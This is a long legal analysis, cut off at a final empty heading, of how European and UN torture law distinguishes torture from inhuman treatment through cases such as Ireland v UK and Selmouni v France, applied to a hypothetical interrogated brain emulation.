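# When Does Mental Suffering Become Torture? The Legal Severity Threshold and Emulated Minds

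## What do the torture treaties forbid, and why does the label matter?

Torture, in international law, is the deliberate infliction of severe pain or suffering on a person, for a purpose such as extracting a confession and with the involvement of a public official. The treaties that forbid torture also forbid cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment that does not amount to torture ("other ill-treatment" for short). Courts have often separated the two by how badly the victim suffered. This is hard to judge in a human being, particularly when nobody physically touched the victim, and harder in an emulated mind, a running software model of a particular human brain that is detailed enough to reproduce that person's thinking and behaviour. Nobody has built one, and no court has ruled on whether mental suffering alone could make the treatment of such a mind torture. Any answer has to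 start from the tests that courts already apply to people, which rest on two texts.

### The two texts

The shorter text is Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights, the 1950 treaty that the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg applies. The whole article reads: "No one shall be subjected to torture or to inhuman or degrading treatment or ..." It defines none of these terms, so the judges have defined them case by case. The Court's *Guide on Article 3 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) summarizes their definitions. The Court's Registry prepares the guide, which does not bind the judges. Treatment is degrading when it humiliates or debases a person, or arouses feelings of fear, anguish or inferiority that could break the person's resistance. The Court has called treatment inhuman because, among other things, officials planned it, kept it up for hours at a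 stretch and caused either bodily injury or intense physical and mental suffering. Torture is deliberate inhuman treatment "causing very serious and cruel suffering", and the Court reads the Convention as attaching a "special stigma" to it.

The longer text is the United Nations' *Convention against Torture and Other Cruel, Inhuman or Degrading Treatment or Punishment* (1984), or Convention Against Torture. It came into force in 1987, and Casey-Maslen, in *The Prohibition of Torture and Ill-Treatment under International Law*, counts 175 states parties at the start of 2025. Article 1 of this treaty does define torture, and the definition has four elements:

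- severe pain or suffering, "whether physical or mental";
- intention, in that someone inflicts the suffering deliberately on a person;
- a purpose, such as getting information or a confession, punishing, intimidating or coercing the victim or someone else, or any reason based on discrimination;
- official involvement, in that a public official or someone acting in an official capacity inflicts the suffering, instigates it, consents to it or acquiesces in it.

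Article 1 excludes pain or suffering that arises only from lawful sanctions, or is inherent in or incidental to them. A lawful prison sentence may make a person miserable without being torture under the article.

The list of purposes is open, since the treaty introduces it with the words "such purposes as". The UN Committee against Torture, the body of ten experts that monitors the treaty, holds that intention and purpose should be determined objectively from the circumstances, without a subjective inquiry into the perpetrator's motives. It took this position in *General Comment No. 2* (2007), its main statement on what the treaty requires of states.

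For a bodiless mind (one with no biological body, though it may have a simulated one), the most important words in Article 1 are "whether physical or mental". In the UN Human Rights Council's *Torture and other cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment or punishment* (2020), the Special Rapporteur on torture, an independent expert who reports to the Council, identified this phrase as the usual legal basis for the idea of psychological torture. He also recorded that some national definitions leave out mental suffering altogether, while others count it only if it results from physical pain or the threat of it, from threats of imminent death, or from profound mental disruption. The Committee and successive Rapporteurs have rejected all of these restrictions as contrary to the treaty. The Rapporteur concluded that torture is a single legal concept, with the same prohibition and the same duties whether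 the suffering is physical, mental or both. Article 1 does not require physical pain. Such a requirement would exclude a bodiless mind regardless of how much it suffered.

Article 16 of the same treaty covers other ill-treatment, meaning cruel, inhuman or degrading acts that involve officials but do not meet the definition of torture in Article 1. It does not define these acts further. According to the UN Committee against Torture, other ill-treatment differs from torture in the severity of the pain and suffering, and it may not require proof of a prohibited purpose.

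### The minimum level of severity and the torture threshold

Courts applying these texts draw two lines. The lower one is the minimum level of severity, and treatment milder than this does not breach Article 3 of the European Convention. The upper one, the torture threshold, separates torture from other ill-treatment.

The lower line depends on all the circumstances, including how long the treatment lasted, its physical or mental effects and, in some cases, the victim's sex, age and health. The European Court of Human Rights guide describes two strip searches that fall on either side of it. In *Wainwright v United Kingdom* (2006), prison officers were discourteous, though not verbally abusive, when they strip-searched a prisoner's visitors. That fell below the minimum level, and the visitors won only under Article 8, which protects private life. In *Valašinas v Lithuania* (2001), the Court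 found it degrading that guards stripped a prisoner naked in front of a female officer and handled his sexual organs, and then his food, without gloves.

All imprisonment involves some distress, so the test for prison conditions is different. The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on the case-law of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025), which covers prisoners' rights, requires hardship beyond "the unavoidable level of suffering inherent in detention". The 28 applicants in *Koureas and Others v Greece*, summarised in legalblog.ie's *Prisoners [ECHR]*, failed to meet this test with their complaint about overall conditions in Grevena Prison. A prisoner who meets it need not show that anyone meant to humiliate him. The lower line is very low when officers deal with a person in custody, because the Court has held since *Bouyid v Belgium* (2015) that any conduct of theirs that diminishes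 human dignity violates Article 3.

The Court also distinguishes torture from inhuman treatment in detention cases. In *Simeonovi v Bulgaria* (2017), a man had spent a long time serving a life sentence in poor conditions under a very restrictive regime. The Court found this treatment inhuman, which put it above the minimum level, but its long duration did not by itself make it torture. In *Nevmerzhitsky v Ukraine* (2005), the Court did find torture, because officials had violently force-fed a detainee on hunger strike without medical need, using handcuffs, a device to hold his mouth open and a rubber tube.

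One can read that contrast as a difference in how much the two men suffered, or in what the officials were doing to them and why. The Council of Europe, in its guidance for public officials, calls the degree of suffering the main difference between torture and inhuman treatment, and adds that torture must also be deliberate. Some lawyers think purpose matters more than severity in distinguishing the two. The UN Committee against Torture concedes that in practice the threshold between the two categories is "often not clear", and the Raoul Wallenberg Institute published *The Element of Severe Pain in the Definition of Torture* (2021) largely because prosecutors and judges have found the severity element difficult to apply.

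### What follows from the label

International law forbids both torture and other ill-treatment, so the boundary between them matters little to the prohibition itself. Article 3 of the European Convention bans torture and degrading treatment alike, with no exception for war, terrorism, public emergency or the victim's own conduct. The UN treaty's text is narrower, because its "no exceptional circumstances" clause mentions only torture, but the Committee considers that states cannot suspend the ban on other ill-treatment either.

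The difference lies in what a state must do about an abuse. Under the Convention Against Torture, the heaviest duties attach expressly to torture:

- Article 3 of the treaty forbids a state to expel, return or extradite a person to a country where there are substantial grounds for believing that he would be in danger of torture.
- Article 4 requires every state party to make torture a crime, along with attempts and complicity, and to set penalties that reflect its gravity.
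- Articles 5 to 8 oblige a state that finds an alleged torturer on its territory either to extradite him or to submit the case to its own prosecutors, even if the acts took place abroad and neither he nor the victim is its national.
- Articles 14 and 15 give the victim an enforceable right to compensation and rehabilitation, and keep statements made under torture out of evidence, except against the torturer.

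Article 16 commits states to preventing other ill-treatment and names four articles that also apply to it. Articles 10 and 11 cover staff training and the review of interrogation and custody rules, and Articles 12 and 13 require a prompt, impartial investigation and a right to complain. On the text alone, an interrogator who flees abroad faces arrest and trial wherever he lands if his acts were torture, but the treaty does not expressly require the receiving country to arrest or try him if they were only inhuman. The rule on return might even apply to an emulated mind, since a state could presumably send one abroad by copying or moving data, although nobody drafted the rule with that in mind.

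The Committee reads the treaty more broadly, holding that Articles 3 to 15 are all obligatory for both torture and other ill-treatment. It points out that Article 16 introduces the four extended articles with the words "in particular", which suggests that the list is not complete. It also argues from experience that the conditions that give rise to ill-treatment frequently make torture easier, so a state that wants to prevent torture has to prevent ill-treatment too. This reading deserves weight as the considered view of the treaty's own monitoring body, but a general comment interprets the treaty and does not amend it. A state that wants to resist the duty to prosecute or extradite in a case of degrading treatment can argue that the drafters named four articles and could easily have named the rest.

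Even the Committee considers it a violation of the treaty to prosecute conduct only as ill-treatment when the elements of torture are present. It argues that making torture a separate crime with its own name alerts perpetrators, victims and the public to the special gravity of the act, strengthens deterrence and makes the offence easier to track.

The label has fewer legal consequences at the European Court of Human Rights. States must investigate arguable claims of any treatment contrary to Article 3, and the bar on removal also covers inhuman or degrading treatment. Northeastern University School of Law's *Freedom from Torture* cites *Soering v United Kingdom*, in which the Court blocked an extradition to the United States because the psychological harm of waiting on death row would be inhuman and degrading. The label still matters mostly for its stigma. In *Tunikova and Others v Russia*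 (2021), victims of domestic violence asked the Court to call what they had suffered torture. The judges accepted that the word would matter to the applicants and could change how the public saw such violence. They declined to decide whether it was torture, because the treatment was plainly severe enough to fall within Article 3 either way.

### Emulated minds and the case to be judged

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) follows Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008) in distinguishing emulation from simulation. A simulation matches a brain's outputs by any means, while an emulation does so by running the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may copy the writer's style well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the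 diary never mentions, it will most likely invent an answer. A true emulation would have the memory itself, or would report that it had none.

Nobody has come close to doing this for a person. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete maps of neural connections only for small animals, and put work on mice and humans at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of human brain mapped at the level of single synapses was about one cubic millimetre of cortex, and researchers had fully checked only 104 of its neurons. Work on fruit flies is much further along. In March 2026 the start-up Eon Systems showed a virtual fly that walked, groomed itself and fed, using a model built on a map of 139,255 neurons. The company's long-term goal is to emulate a human brain, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly in a simulated body*. But the map supplies only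 the wiring and the number of contacts between cells. As Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026) explains, the modellers predicted the remaining properties with other software or gave every neuron the same value. Later in the year hobbyists connected virtual flies to video games, and a Reddit user suggested that this amounted to torturing them. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, replied that nobody had uploaded a fly and that virtual fly brains are not conscious.

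Suppose that somebody one day succeeds and a state security service obtains the emulated mind. Its officers want a confession, and they terrify the mind until it gives them one. Several things could keep this case outside the torture treaties however bad the suffering was, so examining severity requires some assumptions. Assume that the mind is conscious and that the law counts it as a victim, so that it is "a person" under Article 1 of the UN treaty and falls within the "no one" of Article 3 of the European Convention. Its legal status is a large assumption, because the drafters were presumably thinking only of living human beings. Assume also that an official acts deliberately, for a purpose that Article 1 prohibits, and that no lawful sanction is involved.

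The remaining question is whether the suffering is severe enough. A conscious mind might still be unable to suffer severely because it has no body. If the officers' treatment of the mind reaches the minimum level of severity but not the torture threshold, it is still illegal, but the express duties to prosecute or extradite the officers do not apply. If it reaches the torture threshold, the officers are legally torturers, and those duties apply to every state party they enter.

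## Why did the European Court decide in 1978 that the five techniques were not torture?

Police in Northern Ireland used five interrogation techniques on fourteen men, causing acute psychiatric symptoms but no physical injury. In *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (1978), the European Court of Human Rights held that this treatment was inhuman and degrading, but not torture, because the men had not suffered intensely enough. The Court defined torture as deliberate inhuman treatment "causing very serious and cruel suffering". The case is an obvious place to look for guidance on emulated minds because most of the harm was mental, although the techniques also acted on the men's bodies.

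### What the police did to the fourteen men

In August 1971 the authorities in Northern Ireland began to arrest and intern people without trial, in a campaign against the Irish Republican Army (IRA). They picked out twelve of the men arrested on 9 August, and two more arrested in October, for "interrogation in depth" at one or more unidentified centres. Officers of the Royal Ulster Constabulary, the police force, used five techniques in combination:

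- wall-standing, in which a man stood spreadeagled against a wall for hours, with his fingers high above his head and his feet back, so that his weight fell mainly on his fingers and toes;
- hooding, in which the officers kept a black or navy bag over his head, at first all the time except during interrogation;
- noise, a continuous loud hissing in the room where he waited for interrogation;
- deprivation of sleep before interrogations;
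- deprivation of food and drink, which an official British inquiry described as one round of bread and one pint of water every six hours.

Instructors from the English Intelligence Centre had taught the techniques orally at a seminar that April, and the British government conceded that someone at a "high level" had authorised them. The techniques were clearly meant to obtain information, and the two operations identified 700 IRA members and established who was responsible for about 85 unexplained incidents.

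It is less clear how long the men endured this. The European Commission of Human Rights, which at that time established the facts before a case reached the Court, examined the cases of two of the fourteen men in detail, under the code names T 6 and T 13. The police subjected both men to the techniques over four or possibly five days, with breaks of unknown length. T 6 spent 29 hours at the wall and T 13 spent 23, but the Commission did not consider it proved that they had held the stress position throughout. It also could not determine how long they had gone without sleep. The British government called no witness who had been at the centre, and it told the witnesses it did call not to answer questions about the techniques.

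The Commission set out its findings on the effects in its 1976 report, and long extracts from it appear in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Ireland v. the United Kingdom* (2018). Wall-standing hurt, but the pain stopped when the man left the position. Both men lost weight. Both described anxiety, fear, disorientation and isolation, which affected T 13 more strongly because of his personality. (The police had also beaten T 6. The Court dealt with that separately and found it inhuman.)

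The psychiatrists disagreed about the lasting effects on the men. Professors Daly and Bastiaans, whom Ireland had called, expected years of depression, insomnia and a neurotic condition like that of survivors of Nazi persecution. The other two experts thought the acute symptoms had been minor and persisted because everyday life in Northern Ireland was hard for a former detainee. On this evidence, the Commission said only that it could not rule out some after-effects.

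### Why the Commission called it torture

The Commission had already defined torture in the *Greek case* (1969), in which Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands complained about Greece's military government. It defined inhuman treatment as treatment that deliberately causes severe mental or physical suffering that the situation does not justify. Torture is inhuman treatment with a purpose, such as getting information or a confession or inflicting punishment, and is generally an aggravated form of such treatment. The definition therefore includes mental suffering, but it does not specify how much worse the treatment must be to count as "aggravated".

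In 1976 the Commission concluded unanimously that the five techniques were torture. It considered them only in combination, and accepted that a restricted diet or loss of sleep might not breach Article 3 on its own. Its main argument was about the combination's effect on a person's will. Cutting off the senses, especially sight and hearing, "directly affects the personality physically and mentally", it wrote, and someone in that state cannot decide independently whether to resist or give in. Even the most determined prisoner might give in early. The Commission accepted that the combined techniques might not have severe after-effects, but still compared them to the systematic torture of earlier ages and called them "a modern system of torture".

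The Commission also drew on the Convention's drafting history. In 1949 a British delegate, Mr Cocks, proposed an express ban on imprisonment with so much light, darkness, noise or silence "as to cause mental suffering". He withdrew the proposal because the article's general wording already covered his point, and the assembly agreed that the Convention should be read as prohibiting such treatment.

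The Commission's reasoning would apply quite easily to an emulated mind. Such a mind has a will that its captors could try to break, and if it receives any input, they could cut that input off or flood it with noise. The Commission mentioned physical effects on the personality, but its argument does not depend on damage to muscle or bone.

### How the Court reached the opposite result

By the time the case reached the Court, the United Kingdom no longer contested the Commission's finding of torture. It argued instead that a ruling would serve no purpose, since it had abandoned the techniques in 1972 and its Attorney-General had promised in February 1977 never to bring them back. The judges unanimously decided to rule anyway, because their judgments also clarify and develop the Convention's rules. The Court then rejected the finding of torture, although neither government had asked it to.

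The Court's reasoning is in paragraphs 162 to 168. Paragraph 162 lists the factors that decide whether treatment reaches the minimum level of severity: its duration, its physical or mental effects, and sometimes the victim's sex, age and health. The list ends with "etc.", so later courts can add to it. Because it says physical "or" mental effects, treatment that had no bodily effects could still reach the minimum.

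The Court wrote this list for the lower threshold. It gave no separate list for torture, although in 2018 it said that the difference in degree between torture and inhuman treatment must also depend on a number of elements.

The Court noted that the prohibition is absolute and that the techniques amounted to an established practice, then classified them in paragraph 167. It found them inhuman because the police had applied them in combination, with premeditation and for hours at a stretch, and because they caused "at least intense physical and mental suffering" and acute psychiatric disturbances during interrogation. It found them degrading because they could humiliate the men and possibly break their resistance. The Commission had also found the techniques inhuman and degrading.

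The Court held that the distinction between torture and inhuman or degrading treatment "derives principally from a difference in the intensity of the suffering inflicted". It thought the Convention used separate terms to reserve the "special stigma" of torture for very serious and cruel suffering. It found support in a 1975 UN General Assembly declaration, which defined torture as an "aggravated and deliberate form" of other ill-treatment. The Court accepted that the police had used the techniques systematically to extract confessions, names and information, but concluded that the men's suffering lacked "the particular intensity and cruelty implied by the word torture".

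The Court gave no further explanation. It did not compare the fourteen men with anyone whose suffering would have qualified as torture, or say what more torture would have required, such as more hours at the wall or a lasting illness. "Intense" suffering was enough for inhuman treatment, while torture required "very serious and cruel" suffering, but the judges did not explain how to tell them apart. The techniques plainly had the kind of purpose that is central to the definition in the *Greek case*, but this did not change the result.

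The Court voted by sixteen to one that the techniques were inhuman and degrading, and by thirteen to four that they were not torture.

Nothing in the judgment states that the Court discounted the suffering because so much of it was mental, and its ruling on another interrogation centre, Palace Barracks, suggests that it did not. Police there had kicked and beaten prisoners to make them talk. One man's injuries were "massive" according to the medical evidence, and he spent three weeks in a prison hospital wing. The Court agreed unanimously that there had been a practice of inhuman treatment at Palace Barracks, with intense suffering and sometimes substantial physical injury. But it declined by fourteen votes to three to call the practice torture, because the suffering had not reached the required level. The torture threshold in 1978 was very high for physical as well as mental suffering.

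Under the 1978 approach, officers who terrified an emulated mind for several days would probably be guilty of inhuman treatment but not torture. As with the officers at Palace Barracks, this would be because the Court reserved the word "torture" for worse treatment, not because the mind lacked a body.

### The separate opinions

Five judges wrote separately, and they disagreed with the majority in opposite directions. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the British judge, agreed that the techniques were not torture, but he alone denied that they were even inhuman. His argument was largely that calling them inhuman would "debase the currency of normal speech", because it would leave no word for much worse things, such as shutting a man in a blacked-out cell with starving rats. He thought inhuman treatment had to be an atrocity or at least a barbarity. Since torture is worse than inhuman treatment, its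 threshold would have to be higher still.

Fitzmaurice also argued that the states that drafted the Convention in the aftermath of war had extreme cruelty in mind, and that if they now wanted to prohibit milder abuse, they should amend the text themselves. He pointed out that much remained unknown about the length of the hooding, the loss of sleep and the exact posture at the wall, where a slight change could make the position far easier to bear. He doubted that several of the techniques would make most people suffer at all.

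Fitzmaurice's warning about thin evidence was fair, but he pushed it too far. He dismissed the acute psychiatric disturbances by remarking that most people feel "disturbed" during a hostile interrogation, which understates symptoms that even the British government's own expert had described as acute. He was more convincing when he observed that to speak of intense physical suffering "comes very near to speaking of torture". If the Court accepted that the suffering was intense, it could not easily deny that it was torture. Fitzmaurice therefore denied that the suffering was intense, while the four dissenters on torture, Judges Zekia, O'Donoghue, Evrigenis and Matscher, accepted that the techniques were torture.

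Judge Zekia thought the majority had set the threshold for torture too high. The UN declaration on which it relied defines torture as "severe" pain or suffering, and he saw no reason to require extreme intensity, since torture can itself be more or less severe. He also wanted judges to consider the particular victim. He wrote that an elderly, sick man whom officers beat and drag around for hours has been tortured, while the same treatment of a wrestler might be mere rough handling. In another of his examples, an interrogator keeps a mother in one room while her hungry baby screams in the next. Zekia did not claim that this was torture, but he would call it inhuman treatment of them both, even without physical violence.

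Judge Zekia and the Irish judge, O'Donoghue, objected that the Court had overruled a unanimous Commission without new evidence. O'Donoghue stressed that the Commission had heard many witnesses, while the Court had heard none. He also said that torture does not require a rack or thumbscrews, and that in the modern world "torture may be inflicted in the mental sphere".

In his opinion, reproduced by the legal database Lexploria, Judge Evrigenis saw no appreciable difference between the Court's definition of torture and the Commission's, and noted that both concentrate on how the acts affect the victim. If that is right, the two bodies disagreed mostly about how badly the men had suffered. Evrigenis thought the techniques must have caused suffering extreme enough to meet even the strictest definition. He also feared that the majority had an outdated picture of torture, built around violence,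 that could not cover subtler modern methods. Torturers can use these methods, which he described as based on science, to break up a person's personality and crush his will, and he argued that the suffering may have little in common with ordinary physical pain.

Evrigenis had human prisoners in mind, but his objection fits an emulated mind better than anything else in the 1978 opinions. Anyone who could edit or control the inputs to such a mind would have subtler methods than the police had in 1971. His argument still requires severe suffering, however. A court would have to look for it in forms that it might not recognise, and the officers could still argue that there was none.

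Judge Matscher wanted a different test. He thought the distinguishing feature of torture was the systematic, calculated and prolonged use of treatment that causes suffering of a certain intensity, whether to get information, break someone's will or for some other reason. He did not see torture as just a higher degree of inhuman treatment. In his opinion, as published on Lexploria, he called the five techniques "a highly sophisticated and refined system". The more refined the method, he reasoned, the less pain it has to cause to work. A savage beating might therefore hurt far more than the five techniques without being torture.

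Matscher's test explains why a deliberate programme for breaking a person seems worse than a brawl that hurts more, which the majority's scale cannot explain. But he still required suffering of "a certain intensity" and did not say how much, so he only moved the uncertainty to a lower point on the scale. For an emulated mind, his test would make it easier to establish torture against an organised interrogation programme, because the officers' planning would count for a good deal and the court would not have to find the most extreme suffering.

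### Ireland's attempt to reopen the case

In June 2014 the Irish broadcaster RTÉ showed a programme about documents from the British archives, and that December Ireland asked the Court to revise its judgment and hold that the five techniques had been torture. The Court's rules allow revision when a party discovers a fact that might have decisively influenced the outcome, if the Court did not know of it and the party could not reasonably have known.

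The most important documents concerned Dr L., the psychiatrist who had given evidence for the British government. He told the Commission in January 1975 that the techniques would not cause lasting damage. The archives showed that in April 1974 he had examined three others of the fourteen men for the compensation cases they had brought in Northern Ireland. One of them, Mr S.K., had left prison for a mental hospital in 1972. He sobbed during the interview and spoke of contemplating suicide. Another was still nervous and sleeping poorly, and Dr L. apparently did not think he was exaggerating.

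In June 1975, after giving evidence, Dr L. saw Mr S.K. again and reported that his psychiatric symptoms would probably have to be attributed to the interrogation. He added that it would be hard to show that the interrogation had not worsened Mr S.K.'s heart disease. Mr S.K. died within days. A British government paper from October 1974 noted a growing medical view that a mental breakdown could occur many years after such an interrogation, but said there was no certainty either way. Another paper mentioned "substantial medical evidence of lasting psychiatric damage" in T 6, one of the two men whose cases the Commission had studied.

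Ireland's other ground was that the British government had withheld information from the Commission and the Court. In a 1977 letter, for instance, the minister Merlyn Rees told the Prime Minister that ministers had decided to use "methods of torture" in Northern Ireland. After a colleague protested, Rees wrote that "interrogation in depth" would have been a better phrase.

In March 2018 a chamber of seven judges refused the request by six votes to one. They doubted the papers proved that Dr L. had misled anyone. His report on Mr S.K. came after he gave evidence, Mr S.K. had an existing heart condition, and medical opinion had been unsettled at the time. The original judges had known about the British government's reluctance to cooperate and had expressed regret about it.

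The majority of the European Court of Human Rights then held that Ireland's request for revision would fail even if Dr L. had misled the Commission, because the 1978 judgment did not mention long-term effects in its legal assessment. Nothing in it indicated that proof of severe, lasting psychiatric harm would have led the Court to find torture rather than inhuman treatment. The Court began to refer expressly to long-term effects when distinguishing the two only in later cases, and a party cannot use revision to have an old case judged by newer law. The majority also noted that the Commission had found torture despite being uncertain about the after-effects. If it remained doubtful whether a new fact would have been decisive, the final judgment had to stand.

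This is defensible as an application of a strict procedural rule, but it left Ireland with an almost impossible task. The judges in 1978 had explained so little about why the suffering fell short of torture that nobody could show which fact would have changed their minds.

The Irish judge, Síofra O'Leary, dissented. She considered that both grounds disclosed new facts, according to Irish Legal News' *ECtHR*. Scottish Legal News' *ECtHR rules Hooded Men were not tortured, but Irish judge dissents* quotes her complaint that the majority had adopted an "extremely narrow version" of what the Court had been dealing with in the 1970s. International Law Blog's *The dismissal of the revision request in the case of Ireland v UK* (2018) similarly faults the majority for reducing the medical ground to whether Dr L. had misled the Commission. On a broader view, everything the British government knew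 about the effects on the men mattered, whether or not its expert had been honest. The legal scholar Alan Greene thought that O'Leary had struck a better balance between legal certainty and the public interest in holding a state to account. Greene (2018) called the refusal to revise the judgment a missed chance to correct a historic wrong that had done damage around the world. Ireland had similarly submitted that Israel in 1999 and the United States in 2002 had relied on the 1978 judgment to argue that their own conduct was not torture.

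The refusal did not endorse the old classification. Amnesty International emphasised in *Hooded men torture ruling very disappointing says Amnesty* that the Court had not said the techniques fall short of torture as the law defines it today. The UK Supreme Court addressed that question in December 2021 in *McQuillan*, a group of appeals about whether the police in Northern Ireland had to investigate events of the early 1970s, including the treatment of the fourteen men. The judges thought the treatment would probably be classed as torture by the standards of 2021. They did not have to decide the point to resolve the appeals, but their view is consistent with the European Court's case law, which has lowered the torture threshold since *Selmouni v France* (1999).

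## How has the European threshold moved since Selmouni v France?

In *Selmouni v France* (1999), the European Court of Human Rights decided that French police had tortured a prisoner by beating and humiliating him over several days. In 1978 the same Court had refused to call the beatings at Palace Barracks in Northern Ireland torture. The judges in 1999 said that standards had risen, and did not claim that the earlier case was different.

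### The beating and the French courts

Police arrested Ahmed Selmouni, a 49-year-old Dutch and Moroccan national, in Paris on 25 November 1991 on suspicion of supplying heroin. They held him in nearby Bobigny for almost three days. The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Selmouni v. France* (1999) reproduces his account. He said that on the first night officers made him kneel, pulled his hair, punched him, stood on his feet and hit him with something like a baseball bat. He said that on the second night they beat him for about six hours and made him run down a corridor while officers on either side tripped him. According to his account, one officer exposed his penis to him and then urinated on him. Selmouni also said that officers placed lit blowlamps about a metre from his bare feet and threatened to inject him with a syringe, and that one of them raped him with a truncheon.

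Several doctors examined Selmouni during and after these days and found more injuries as time went on. On 7 December a court-appointed expert, Dr Garnier, recorded bruises and abrasions from his face to his feet. The officers claimed Selmouni had struggled when they arrested him. Dr Garnier concluded in 1998 that a struggle could explain some of the injuries, but not those on the legs and buttocks, which had appeared later. In 1993, however, he had written that the injuries had "no serious features" and justified five days off work.

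In March 1999 a court in Versailles convicted four officers of assaulting Selmouni and gave them prison sentences of three or four years. It rejected his argument that they had tortured him, partly because the criminal code in force in 1991 did not classify such acts as torture. On appeal that July, the judges upheld the assault convictions but acquitted the officers of indecent assault for lack of evidence. They suspended every sentence except three months of the senior officer's. They considered the offences exceptionally serious but saw no sign of a concerted plan. The European Court gave its judgment four weeks later, sitting as a Grand Chamber, the panel of seventeen judges that hears its most important cases.

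### How the Grand Chamber reached torture

France argued that Selmouni's treatment was not torture. It cited Dr Garnier's remark about "no serious features" and the Court's own case law, including the 1978 judgment on Northern Ireland. The argument from case law was reasonable, because anyone reading that judgment in 1991 would have expected the Court to call the treatment inhuman but not torture.

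When a healthy person enters police custody and comes out injured, the state has to give a plausible explanation. France had none, so the Grand Chamber accepted most of Selmouni's account. The exceptions were the alleged rape, which he had reported too late for medical evidence to prove or disprove, and the damage to his sight, which an eye specialist could not link to the blows.

The judges then turned to the word "torture", in paragraphs 95 to 105. They repeated the 1978 formula about "very serious and cruel suffering", then worked through the elements of Article 1 of the Convention Against Torture, which had not existed in 1978. The medical certificates proved physical suffering. The judges thought Selmouni had "undoubtedly" suffered mentally as well, although they regretted that the French authorities had never ordered a psychological report. The officers had hurt him intentionally, while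 on duty, to make him confess. The only remaining question was whether his pain or suffering was "severe".

In *Selmouni*, the Court held that the severity required for torture is relative and depends on the same circumstances as the minimum level, such as the length of the treatment and the victim's health. In 1978 it had listed these circumstances only for the minimum level. Since *Selmouni*, a victim alleging torture has had to show greater severity, judged by the same circumstances.

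The Grand Chamber then explained why it could depart from earlier results. It relied on *Tyrer v United Kingdom*, a case about judicial corporal punishment decided three months after the Northern Ireland case, for the principle that the Convention is a "living instrument" which courts must interpret in the light of present-day conditions. The Grand Chamber concluded that acts once classed as inhuman and degrading could be torture in future. It reasoned that society was demanding an "increasingly high standard" of human rights protection, which "correspondingly and inevitably" required greater firmness towards those who breached those rights.

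The judges then applied the test to Selmouni. They presumed that so many blows would cause substantial pain whatever a person's state of health, and noted that the marks covered almost all of his body. They found that the threats and sexual humiliation would have been "heinous and humiliating for anyone". The assaults had also continued over several days of questioning, so the officers could not blame a single tense moment. The judges concluded that the physical and mental violence, considered as a whole, had caused severe suffering, was "particularly serious and cruel", and amounted to torture.

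### What changed and what did not

The intensity of the suffering is still the main distinction between torture and other ill-treatment, and the European Court of Human Rights' August 2025 guide to Article 3 still cites *Ireland v United Kingdom* (1978) for this rule. *Selmouni* changed how much suffering is enough. The comparison with the 1971 beatings in the *Ireland* case is imperfect, because the Court was then assessing a practice that affected many prisoners, and Selmouni's captors added threats and sexual humiliation to the blows. But the Grand Chamber did not rely on any such difference.

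The Court lowered the threshold without openly changing its definition of torture. It used the UN treaty's "severe" alongside its own "very serious and cruel", as if the two meant the same thing. Judge Zekia, one of the 1978 dissenters, had objected that "severe" sets a lower bar. The Grand Chamber moved quite close to his position when it made the last step of its analysis a question of whether the suffering was "severe".

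Purpose also became part of the test. In 1978 the purpose of the interrogations had made no difference to the result. In *Selmouni* the judges checked for a purpose before they considered severity, and the guide now lists a "purposive element" in addition to the severity of the treatment. In principle this makes torture harder to prove, but purpose is rarely hard to establish in an interrogation case.

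Some of this reasoning would help an emulated mind. The judges inferred mental suffering from what the officers had done, without a psychological report, and asked how the humiliations would affect anyone. A court could reason the same way about a victim no doctor can examine. But Selmouni also had bruises over most of his body, and the judges never had to decide whether the threats and humiliation alone would have been torture.

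### Has the threshold kept falling?

Yildiz (2023), in *New Court, New Thresholds, New Obligations*, argues that the Court has set lower and lower thresholds for finding a violation since it became a permanent body in November 1998. On her account, the new Court had wider discretion than the old one and felt less need to offer states trade-offs, and it soon undid compromises that the old Court had made with governments over national security. Other scholars describe a similar trend across human rights law as "raising the bar", meaning that courts demand more of states.

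*El-Masri v the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia* (2012) supports her. According to the European Court of Human Rights guide, agents handcuffed and hooded a man, forcibly undressed him and held him on the ground while they administered a suppository, as part of an "extraordinary rendition", or secret transfer outside the law. The Grand Chamber called this torture and stressed that the measures were combined and premeditated. In 1978 the Court had also described the five techniques as combined and premeditated, but it did not call them torture.

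Most of the other findings of torture in the guide are poor evidence that the threshold has kept falling. They include cases in which officials hung prisoners by their arms, beat the soles of their feet, raped them or beat them to death. Before *Selmouni*, the Court had already found that hanging a prisoner by his arms was torture in *Aksoy v Turkey* (1996), and that the rape and abuse of a detainee was torture in *Aydın v Turkey* (1997). *Lapunov v Russia* (2023) is closer to *Selmouni*. Police in Chechnya held a man incommunicado in a basement because he was gay, beat him with plastic pipes and threatened him with rape. The Court found torture, which suggests that the 1999 standard has held, but not that the threshold has fallen further.

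Yildiz's main example after *Selmouni* is *Nevmerzhitsky v Ukraine* (2005), in which officials violently force-fed a prisoner on hunger strike. Their purpose was clearly not to extract information or a confession. In her view, the Court found torture because of the severity of the treatment and the suffering it caused, and set aside intent. An experienced judge told her in an interview that a clear intention will always be decisive, but that the result will depend on severity when intention is hard to prove. She concludes that the Court could then classify a growing number of violent acts as torture, with or without proof of intent.

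This reading is open to challenge. Force-feeding a man who is resisting is deliberate, so only a purpose could have been missing. But coercion is one of the purposes in Article 1 of the UN treaty, and a lawyer could plausibly describe the feeding as coercion, since the officials were breaking a prisoner's protest against his will. On that view, *Nevmerzhitsky* fits the ordinary definition and does not relax it. Even if Yildiz is right, the case shows that the Court asked for less proof of purpose, not that it accepted milder suffering, because the treatment was clearly brutal.

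In *Gäfgen v Germany* (2010), however, the Grand Chamber held that police who threatened a suspect with torture had treated him inhumanely but had not tortured him. It also found inhuman treatment rather than torture in *Simeonovi v Bulgaria* (2017), which concerned a long-term prisoner held in poor conditions. Yildiz herself accepts that the trend can slow or even reverse. The evidence fits a large drop in the threshold around the time of *Selmouni* better than a steady fall ever since.

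### The lower line and the slap in Bouyid v Belgium

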